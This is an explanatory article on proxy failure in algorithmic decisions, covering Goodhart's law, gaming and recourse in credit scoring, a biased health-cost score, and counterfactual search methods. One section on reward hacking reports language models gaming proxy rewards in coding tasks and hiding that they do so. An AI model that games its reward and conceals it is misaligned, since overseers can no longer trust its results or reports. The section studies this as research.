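# Proxy failure in algorithmic decisions: Goodhart's law, gaming and misdirected recourse

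## Scores, proxies and advice to people who are refused

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies often use scores to make decisions about people. The organisation collects facts about each applicant, combines them into a number and compares the number with a cut-off. Applicants at or above the cut-off get the loan, the interview or the benefit. The facts are the *features*, the cut-off is the *threshold*, and the whole procedure is a *decision rule*. Sometimes a person writes the formula for the score by hand, but often a computer fits it to the records of past applicants whose outcomes the organisation knows.

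When an organisation makes a decision about someone, it can almost never measure the *target*, which is what it wants to know. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and an employer wants to know whether an applicant will do the job well. The organisation therefore uses *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for the target. A proxy can be an input to the score, such as the number of credit cards an applicant has. It can also be the outcome that the model learns to predict. A lender that cares about repayment over twenty years may train its model on missed payments in the first twelve months, because those are the data it has. Some proxies make obvious sense, while others are used only because of a pattern in old records. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) mentions a real résumé-screening tool that favoured applicants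 named Jared and applicants who had played lacrosse at high school.

### Recourse, explanation and appeal

*Recourse* is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing things they can change. The word also covers advice on how to do so. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) gave the first formal treatment of recourse in machine learning in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They take a fixed rule and one refused person, list the changes that person could make (such as a higher income, but not a lower age), rate the difficulty of each, and search for the easiest change that reverses the decision. If no permitted change reverses it, the person has no recourse, and the organisation will keep refusing them for as long as it uses the rule.

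A *flipset* is a list of such changes, each enough to reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues give a hypothetical example for a person refused credit, with three options: go from five credit cards to three, pay a debt down from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. A rule that gives everyone recourse at a lenient threshold may leave some people with none at a strict one. Recourse may also exist only in theory, for example if it requires a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million.

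Lenders in the United States must send refused applicants a notice with the principal reason for the refusal. Applicants may not be able to act on that reason, so Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset to the notice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give a broader argument for recourse, which is that people make long-term plans in which each step depends on the one before. For example, a person may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan, and the person can plan again only if they know what would change the decision.

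Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish explaining a refusal from advising the person refused. Their example is a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank turns her down for a mortgage. She may want to know why, and what to do about it. A *counterfactual explanation* addresses the first question by stating the smallest change in her recorded features that would have changed the decision. Anyone who has the decision rule can work that out. Advice is harder because she has to act in the world to change her record, and changing one feature also changes others. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her years with the same employer to zero. Karimi and colleagues therefore hold that sound recommendations need causal knowledge of how the features affect one another, which past records alone cannot supply.

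Even a perfect answer to both of her questions leaves out whether she will be more likely to repay once she has the new record. The bank should care about this, and most problems with recourse start with leaving it out.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse in the narrow sense from *appeal*. If a person defaulted on several loans, their file is accurate and only a change in their circumstances will help. If the file shows a default on a loan that they repaid on time, they have nothing to change, and the lender should correct the file. Refused applicants may not know which case is theirs, because a bare list of features to change looks the same in both. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a notice that describes the profile that would have won approval, tells applicants whom to contact if they believe they already fit it, and gives everyone else a date by which to make the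 changes. A successful appeal always makes the record more accurate, but recourse is not guaranteed to improve the target.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for the risk in acting on a proxy, comes from monetary policy. The memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes its origin. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and in work published in 1970 he and a colleague estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone would keep the money supply in check if the relationship held. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the estimates implied.

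Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime itself. Banks that were now free to compete for deposits offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and redepositing the money. This increases the measured stock of money without anyone earning or spending more. A narrower measure of money behaved much as before. Other developed countries had similar experiences at the time, and the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

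Goodhart turned the observation into a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the 1975 wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), took the law from Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability, in the form most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is a number that people aim at, which is called a proxy above. Her example was the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell's work on evaluating social programmes in the 1970s, is similar: the more a quantitative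 indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

The words "tend to" in the 1975 version are worth keeping, because some regularities hold up when people act on them. Strathern's sentence lacks these words, and so does Goodhart's own restatement in the 1997 memoir, where the regularity "will collapse". Goodhart's law was a quip about a few years of monetary data, and nobody had derived it from anything. Proxies also fail in several distinct ways. A small loan example can contain one regularity that holds and one that breaks.

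### An invented loan

The lender, the applicant and all the numbers here are invented. The lender predicts repayment with this formula:

predicted repayment (%) = 44 + 5 × (months of savings) + 8 × (credit cards)

"Months of savings" means the number of months the applicant could cover their living costs from savings. The lender approves anyone who scores 74 or more.

An applicant with two months of savings and two credit cards scores 44 + 10 + 16 = 70. The lender refuses the application because the score is four points too low. Suppose the applicant's true chance of repaying is also 70 per cent, so the score is exactly right. Either of two changes would raise the score enough for approval.

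| Change | Cost | Score | True chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | 70% |
| Open a third credit card | €50 | 78 | 70% |
| Save one more month of living costs | €1,500 | 75 | 75% |

Both changes belong in this person's flipset. A method that looks for the cheapest change will pick the card, because a point of score costs €6.25 through the card and €300 through savings, but the card does nothing for repayment. Opening the card is usually called *gaming*, which means raising the score without changing the target, while saving is called *improvement* because it changes the target itself. A stricter threshold would not help much. If the lender required a score of 80, two new cards at €50 each would bring the score to 86, while reaching 80 through savings would take two more months of savings, at a cost of €3,000.

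The card is a standard example. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses dummy credit card accounts to illustrate a step that raises a credit score without making anyone better able to repay. In the sample flipset from Ustun and colleagues, the applicant has to give up two cards instead of adding one, but the worry is the same, because people can change how many cards they hold without changing much else about their finances.

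The lender's data was sound. Among past borrowers with two months of savings, 70% of those with two cards repaid, compared with 78% of those with three. One plausible reason is that card companies do their own vetting and had mostly given third cards to people with steady incomes who paid their bills. The lender had no record of how steady anyone's income was, so the number of cards stood in for it. Eight points per card was the correct weight for predicting repayment among people who had got their cards in the ordinary way, and a lender that dropped it would have predicted worse.

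The advice puts that weight to a different use. The eight points come from comparing *different people*, who differ in their number of cards and also in whatever usually goes along with having more cards. The refused applicant needs a comparison between their own future with a third card and their own future without it, and in the example that difference is zero. If the applicant adds *m* months of savings and *c* cards, then

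score = 70 + 5*m* + 8*c*

true chance = 70 + 5*m*

and the score is too high by 8 points for every new card. Testing the formula on past borrowers would not reveal the problem. It would pass, since none of those people had opened a card in order to pass the test.

Savings are different because, by assumption, they directly help with repayment. Someone with savings can still pay the instalment in a month when the boiler breaks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter people's behaviour, says that recourse is supposed to leave the link between features and true outcome unchanged, so that people who acquire new features do about as well as people who already had them. The survey's example is a loan applicant who learns that they need to earn more money. In the invented case, an extra month of savings meets this condition, but the new card violates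 it.

The example simplifies real lending in two ways. A lender never sees the right-hand column of the table, only a score and, much later, whether the borrower repaid. A third card is also unlikely to have exactly zero effect, since it might help someone through a bad month or add to debts they are already struggling with. Working out which features actually change the target is hard, and a fitted formula does not help.

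Suppose instead that the applicant had three months of savings all along and the lender missed one of their accounts. Their correct score is 75, their true chance of repayment was 75 per cent from the start, and they can appeal with a bank statement. If the letter mentioned only the card, they would pay €50 for an approval they already deserved.

### Who loses by bad advice

The most direct harm is unearned approval, where the lender in the example lends to someone whose true chance of repaying is below its own threshold. Out of every 100 people who follow the card advice, 30 will fail to repay, where the lender expected 22, so some borrowers take on debts they cannot afford. Applicants can also waste their effort even when they do exactly what the advice asks. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that when many people follow advice in a contest for limited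 places, they can push up the threshold that each of them was trying to reach. The advice is also harder for some people to follow than for others. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46 per cent of American adults could not meet a $400 emergency without selling something or borrowing, and people in that position can hardly save an extra €1,500. Finally, the score itself can stop working. Avasarala and colleagues describe how the model loses accuracy, the lender has to keep redesigning it, and the advice it gave to earlier applicants no longer gets them approved.

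## Finding the gap between the score and the goal

Testing the hypothetical loan formula on past borrowers could not have revealed the problem with the credit cards. An audit works better if it starts by listing separately the target, the outcome the model is trained to predict, and the features it uses as inputs. Organisations easily confuse the target with the training outcome, because the database column for that outcome is often named after the target.

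*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the items in a patient's record that best predict a later stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, such as an accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, made no sense as risk factors. They ranked highly because the model was trained to predict a billing code for stroke, which a patient gets only after seeing a doctor, having the right tests and receiving the diagnosis. People who use a lot of health care are more likely to complete these steps, so the model had mostly learned to identify those people.

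| | Stroke model | Mortgage lender | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Having a stroke | Repaying over twenty years | What would the organisation measure if it could measure anything? |
| Training outcome | A billing code for stroke | No missed payment in the first twelve months | Who has one without the other, and do they belong to particular groups? |
| Inputs | Earlier items in the record | Savings, number of cards | Why does this feature go along with the outcome? |

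Answering the question about the training outcome requires data from outside the model, ideally a second measurement of the target, even if only for a small sample. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tried out on hospital readmission models, places this question in the design stage, before training. Common sense can help somewhat with checking the inputs. If a breast lump predicts stroke, for example, someone should ask what the model is really predicting.

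### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways using a proxy can break its link with the goal. In the paper's basic set-up, someone with incomplete knowledge picks a threshold and accepts every case whose proxy value reaches it, as a lender does with a score. This selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, while causal and adversarial failure require someone to change something.

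*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional as players than they are in height. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this, since selecting high values of an inexact measure also selects errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to mark down an extreme value. Both can be right, because marking down corrects the team's expectations but doesn't identify which tall candidates play badly. An auditor would see actual results fall short of predictions from the first intake, by an amount that grows smoothly with the score, while higher scorers still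 do better than lower ones.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection picks out cases unlike the ones used to build the formula. For an applicant with no savings and ten credit cards, the invented lender's formula gives 44 + 80 = 124, a predicted repayment rate of 124 per cent. Eight points per card may describe people with one to four cards quite well, and the straight line does harm only when someone uses it far outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and distinguish it from a change of regime, where the formula is exactly right for the observed range but a different process applies beyond it. In both cases, errors are small across most of the range and large where the lender has few past borrowers. The lender can find where such errors are likely by counting the past borrowers who resemble each high scorer.

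*Causal* failure begins when the decision-maker acts on the proxy or on something connected with it. Suppose a school admits pupils to an advanced class by a test, and its teachers coach everyone in exam technique. Manheim and Garrabrant use coaching like this as an example of intervening on a shared cause. Two tests that used to agree, partly because some pupils were good at exams in general, will probably agree less after the coaching. A cruder intervention is to change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the marks, which does nothing for learning. A lender that gave every refused applicant a free third card would be doing the same. To detect causal failure, an auditor can compare people with equal features and check whether those who got the feature through the intervention do worse than those who already had it.

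*Adversarial* failure requires people with goals of their own. American schools have judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, and some teachers and principals responded by altering the scores. Thomas and Uminsky point out that an honest teacher may then lose their job, because pupils who arrive with inflated scores seem to get worse when their scores return to ordinary levels. Signs of adversarial failure include a cluster of results just past the threshold and a disagreement between official and independent figures. When English hospitals had a target for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Sometimes the incentive creates the adversaries. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid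 for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The historical point is fair, since the British money figures went wrong after banks and their customers changed their behaviour, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. Regressional failure still belongs on an auditor's list, because someone who does not know about it may mistake an ordinary shortfall among high scorers for gaming. Timing helps to distinguish the types of failure. Regressional failure will show up in old records that the model has not seen, as will extremal failure if those records contain enough extreme cases. Causal and adversarial failure usually appear only once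 the organisation starts using the score.

### When the highest scorers are worse

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the mathematics of selection in a very simple model:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Here *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. The paper examines what happens to *G* as the decision-maker accepts a shrinking share of cases, choosing those with the highest *M*. Most of the analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal, so strong and weak applicants are equally likely to be lucky.

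The answer depends on the *tails* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen, so a very high score usually belongs to a strong applicant who also had some luck. With heavy tails, as in a power law, an occasional error is many times the usual size, and such an error becomes the most likely explanation for a very high score.

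In an invented example, half of 2,000 applicants are strong, with a true quality of 80, and half are weak, with a true quality of 60. With thin-tailed errors, a quarter of each group score 10 points too low, a quarter score 10 points too high, and the rest are scored correctly. With heavy-tailed errors, the scores are the same except that ten of the correctly scored people in each group instead score 100 points too high, perhaps because a clerk merged two files.

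| Cut-off | Accepted, thin tails | Share strong | Accepted, heavy tails | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,250 | 80% | 1,260 | 79% |
| 80 | 750 | 100% | 760 | 99% |
| 90 | 250 | 100% | 270 | 96% |
| 100 | 0 | – | 20 | 50% |

With thin tails, raising the cut-off never makes the accepted group worse. With the merged files, raising it improves the group up to 80 and makes it worse after that. At 100, the lender does no better than choosing applicants at random.

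El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless for the goal and *strong* when it does harm. If goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the accepted cases falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the average goal first rises with selection and then falls back to its level without selection, as in the table. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works very well among the highest-scoring cases.

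They also give a rough limit on selectivity for heavy-tailed errors. The accepted share should not fall below √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. With a correlation of 0.9, a lender could accept no fewer than about the top half of applicants, and with 0.99, no fewer than the top 14 per cent. Safely accepting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Their rule for normal errors is far looser, and at a correlation of 0.99 it allows a share as small as about one in 50 billion. The strict limit is a warning rather than a general standard, since it can be far too cautious. In one of their own examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, harm starts at a share of about one in four million, while the rule would have put it near one in 256.

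Independence is a lot to assume about people. If 15 of the 20 merged files belonged to weak applicants, only a quarter of those above 100 would be strong, which is worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when error and goal are related. For normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error, the average goal of people above a high cut-off *m*, counted from the mean, is approximately

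*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 the fraction is 0.8, so a cut-off ten points above average yields people about eight points above average on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation among the accepted fades.

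They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which people with low goal values tend to have larger errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the average goal value down to its minimum. The fall is faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a low goal value. An auditor therefore needs to know who gets the large errors as well as how large they are. This also affects how much of a rule is safe to disclose. A lender can start by comparing repayment in the top score band with repayment in the band below.

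### A health score trained on cost

The best-known real case involves errors that varied with race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to a commercial score in everyday use, its inputs, its training outcome and the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get such access. American health systems use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the tool in the study, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

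The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its developers excluded race from the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

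Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The score could predict cost accurately and still understate Black patients' illness because they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to lower trust and poorer treatment in the health system.

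Cost is a *biased proxy* for need here because it changes who gets help and differs between groups with the same need, and nothing about need justifies the difference. The programme also partly aims to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that aim. They argue that *avoidable* cost would suit it better, because such programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital rather than reducing costs across the board. The underlying target is the benefit a patient would get from the programme, and the health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

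Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Among patients ranked in the top 3 per cent, 14.1 per cent were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was less accurate about cost. The patients it chose accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those chosen by the total-cost model. The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. That simulation used people's actual illnesses, which nobody knows when handing out places, so the retrained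 model is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

Doctors corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn names at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy because, as with the stroke model, a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients more often go undiagnosed, the true gap in health is larger than the gap in the study's counts.

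According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a training outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Obermeyer and colleagues report that this cut the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758. This figure doesn't show how many hospitals went on to use the new algorithm.

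Later work has used the case to study how to audit a model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of input features, which matters because a feature can improve the prediction of cost while making the choice of patients worse. Distance from a clinic could be such a feature, since living far away may reduce spending without reducing illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable and well-measured quantity. The calibration results support this, since an auditor who tested the model only against the outcome it was trained on would have found almost nothing wrong.

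Nobody offered these patients recourse, but we can infer the advice from the model, which used insurance claims to predict spending. To reach the threshold, a patient just below it would probably have had to spend more on care by seeing more specialists, filling more prescriptions and undergoing more procedures. Some of that care might help, and getting an unrecorded illness diagnosed would make the file more accurate. But an unnecessary scan could also raise the score, and a patient who controlled their diabetes cheaply could score lower as a result. The advice would also be hardest to follow for people whose scores were low because they could not easily get care, which is one reason to use recourse as a test for bias between groups.

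### Features that matter and features that should

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call a feature *descriptively* relevant if it makes a difference to the decision, and *normatively* relevant if it should. Past spending was descriptively relevant to the health score, but its normative relevance depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness. Race is likely to affect the bail decisions of a model trained on historical court data, although most people would agree that it should not.

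The distinction complicates accusations of gaming. If software that scores video interviews favours smiling, an applicant can put on a smile. A Black job-seeker may put a different name on a CV so that employers will take it seriously, and a woman applying for an academic post may remove signs of her gender. All three change something that has no bearing on how well they would do the job. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that manipulation may be justified when the rule is blatantly unfair, as with the name. An applicant who evades an irrelevant test leaves the employer no less informed about the target, and may even remove an error. The invented credit card is different because the number of cards did carry information about repayment before anyone acted on it.

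Organisations can seldom measure the normative features directly, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect some people to be wrongly approved and others wrongly refused. They see no automatic solution, and ask organisations to choose proxies carefully and audit the gap regularly. They also suggest a panel of experts and people with a stake in the decision, since computer scientists have no special training in what ought to count. They don't specify an audit procedure, but one used in the health study is to find a measurement of the target that the model did not use and compare groups at equal scores. A panel would still have to decide what the target is. Audits need to be regular because a proxy can pass at first and fail once applicants have learned about it.

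### Applicants and learning systems

Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem *reward hacking*. A system receives a numerical reward that stands in for what its designers want, and it learns to get a high reward without doing what they want. Thomas and Uminsky mention a Go program that learned to pass forever when its rules allowed passing. They note that the term usually refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, while they are interested in systems where people and algorithms both act.

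*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton 2022) applies the four kinds of Goodhart failure to language models. Developers often train such a model against a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict how good an answer is. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may score answers higher for being long, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. This is causal failure, and it has the same structure as the case of the third credit card. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments, because they thought the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That has since changed, and Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites evidence of language models that reward-hack in coding and problem-solving and hide that they do so.

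John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that cases like these in institutions, evolution and artificial intelligence share a single mechanism: whenever a goal depends on optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system, pressure builds for the proxy to diverge from the goal. Lending and reward hacking differ in who does the optimising. In lending, thousands of applicants do it, each with their own aims, costs and knowledge of the rule, and most can make only a few changes. In reward hacking, the training process does it on the designers' behalf and may search an enormous number of possibilities. The proxy can then fail even if everyone involved wants what the designers want.

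A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how far such a search can go wrong. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user, and scored each with a measure that underestimated how addicted the user would become. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the setting that scored highest on it achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that real recommendation systems behave this way.

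Recourse combines the two problems because a program that searches for the cheapest way to raise an applicant's score is itself optimising a proxy. It found the €50 credit card by comparing the cost of every permitted change. Without the program, an applicant might never have thought of the card, or might have started saving. Automated advice can therefore lead people to game a score without intending to.

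### What exactly is wrong with a proxy?

Neth's paper is part of a philosophical dispute about why these failures are bad. Proxies leave things out by definition, but they also make decisions possible when the real goal is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, starting from a model that the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, people value several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising the proxy completely drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, moving resources from it to a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy further.

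Whether this is bad overall depends on how much the omitted features matter. In Neth's example, overall value is the sum of two features, but the proxy includes only one. The best achievable combination has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives 4.25 of the measured feature and none of the other. For someone who began with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but for someone who began with 2 of each, it rises slightly from 4 to 4.25.

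Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a condition called Compactness, which says roughly that nobody can trade one feature for another without limit while the result stays feasible and above a given level of value. Neth finds it both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies that things would get worse if the omitted features could fall far enough, but in the example they stop at zero, and the person who started with 2 of each still gains. The condition is also too strong, since it rules out any scale of value with a lower bound, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

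Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state always keeps some omitted feature above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy misses the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers have some significance now, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the department will end up worse off than it started.

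An auditor can use the same distinction to decide what to compare a score with. Obermeyer and colleagues showed a loss against an achievable alternative, because a better health score was available. They did not show that patients were worse off than with no score, and their cost model still found many seriously ill people. Neth's results are also a limited guide to lending or hiring, because they concern the long run and the model leaves out strategic behaviour by other people. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when the true goal begins to suffer, but someone has to notice the damage, which may appear late or have other causes.

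In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) argues that people and institutions should keep working out what they value in light of their own experience. For Nguyen, the wrong lies in handing that work to someone else by adopting a ready-made metric as the thing they care about, so that "we buy our values off the rack". Neth agrees that something is wrong in such cases, but uses proxy failure to explain why it is often bad. If a hospital's score were a good proxy and led to excellent outcomes, Neth's argument would not count against it, while Nguyen could still object that the staff had stopped asking what "need" means. Answering that objection would take something other than outcome data, such as a panel with the authority to reconsider the target.

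## Working out what the rule tells people to do

An organisation can choose its target carefully and still not know what its score encourages people to do. To find out, it can compute which changes would get each refused applicant approved. Simple arithmetic was enough for the invented loan, where the choice was between a third card and another month of savings. A real model may have dozens of inputs and no readable formula, so a computer has to search for the changes. Someone first has to decide which changes count as possible and how hard each one is.

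### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turn the training of a model around. Training holds the past records fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit them. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's record until the prediction changes. It looks for the record *x′* that minimises

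λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the person's present record, *f* is the model, *y′* is the score the person needs and *d* measures the distance between the two records. The first term is a penalty for missing the score, and the second is a penalty for straying from the present record. The program solves this repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to *y′*.

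The difficulty is in *d*, because a point on an exam and a point of grade average are different things. Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on data about American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the record that would give each student an average prediction. These are the results for one student whose prediction was below average:

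| Distance used in the search | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Present record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's typical deviation from its median | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Every row uses the same model. With the unscaled distance, a one-point change in grade average counts the same as a one-point change in exam score, so the search returns an impossible grade average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last distance, partly because it tends to change few features, but they call it a first choice to refine for each task.

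They also admit that their search treats features as independent of one another. They defend this partly on the grounds that counterfactuals can also help people find errors in their files, and errors in different fields may well be unrelated. The assumption is more worrying for someone using a counterfactual to plan what to do next year. In the published examples, the search also changed the race of two of the five students from Black to white, which is evidence about the model but not something the students can act on.

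### Allowed actions and their costs

Ustun and colleagues exclude such results by stating in advance what each person can change. Their problem is to

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is a list of changes, and the *action set* *A*(*x*) contains every combination of changes open to a person with record *x*. An action set might let education rise but not fall, allow only whole numbers of credit cards, and keep age fixed.

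For linear rules, which add up weighted features as the invented lender's does, they solve this as an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The method lists the permitted new values for each feature and calculates their costs in advance. A solver then picks one value per feature so that the total score reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost. If no combination reaches it, the solver proves that none exists. A search that simply fails to find a combination doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one.

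The first solution becomes the first item in the flipset. The program then forbids that combination of features and solves again. For the invented applicant, it would return the card, then the savings, then both together for €1,550, which is unnecessary because either alone would be enough. In a flipset computed from real credit data, a person who had paid nothing on their latest bill could qualify by paying $790, or by paying $515 and increasing the number of months with a zero balance in the past six from one to two.

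Ustun and colleagues offer two ready-made cost functions, both based on a person's rank in the population. The audit function measures the largest change in rank required in any single feature. A cost of 0.25 means that every route to approval moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. The flipset function measures how much the share of people ranked higher has to shrink proportionally, so the same change in percentile has a higher cost near the top. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income shrinks that share from 50 to 45 per cent, at a cost of about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th halves it, at a cost of about 0.69. By default, both functions assume that the same move in rank is equally hard for every feature, although an expert can set other weights.

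In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained nine credit models on records of 30,000 people, varying only how strongly the training favoured models with few features. Accuracy hardly changed. When the preference was weakest, everyone had recourse, but as it grew stronger the models dropped features that people could change, and some people lost their only means of recourse. Among those who still had recourse, its median difficulty, on the paper's measure, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Ustun and colleagues note that a lender could record recent defaults instead, so that an old default would eventually stop counting.

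Another experiment removed everyone under 35 from the training data to imitate lenders with few records of young borrowers. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model and 0.14 under a model trained on all ages, even though both models approved the same share of people overall.

One of the flipsets from that experiment, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which no lender wants. The dataset has several overlapping measures of lateness, and a linear model can give one of them a favourable weight while the others count against the applicant. That is probably what happened here. Barring increases in late payments from the action set would remove the advice, but the model would still reward the late payment. A lender therefore needs a narrow action set for writing letters to applicants and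 a wide one for auditing what its rule rewards.

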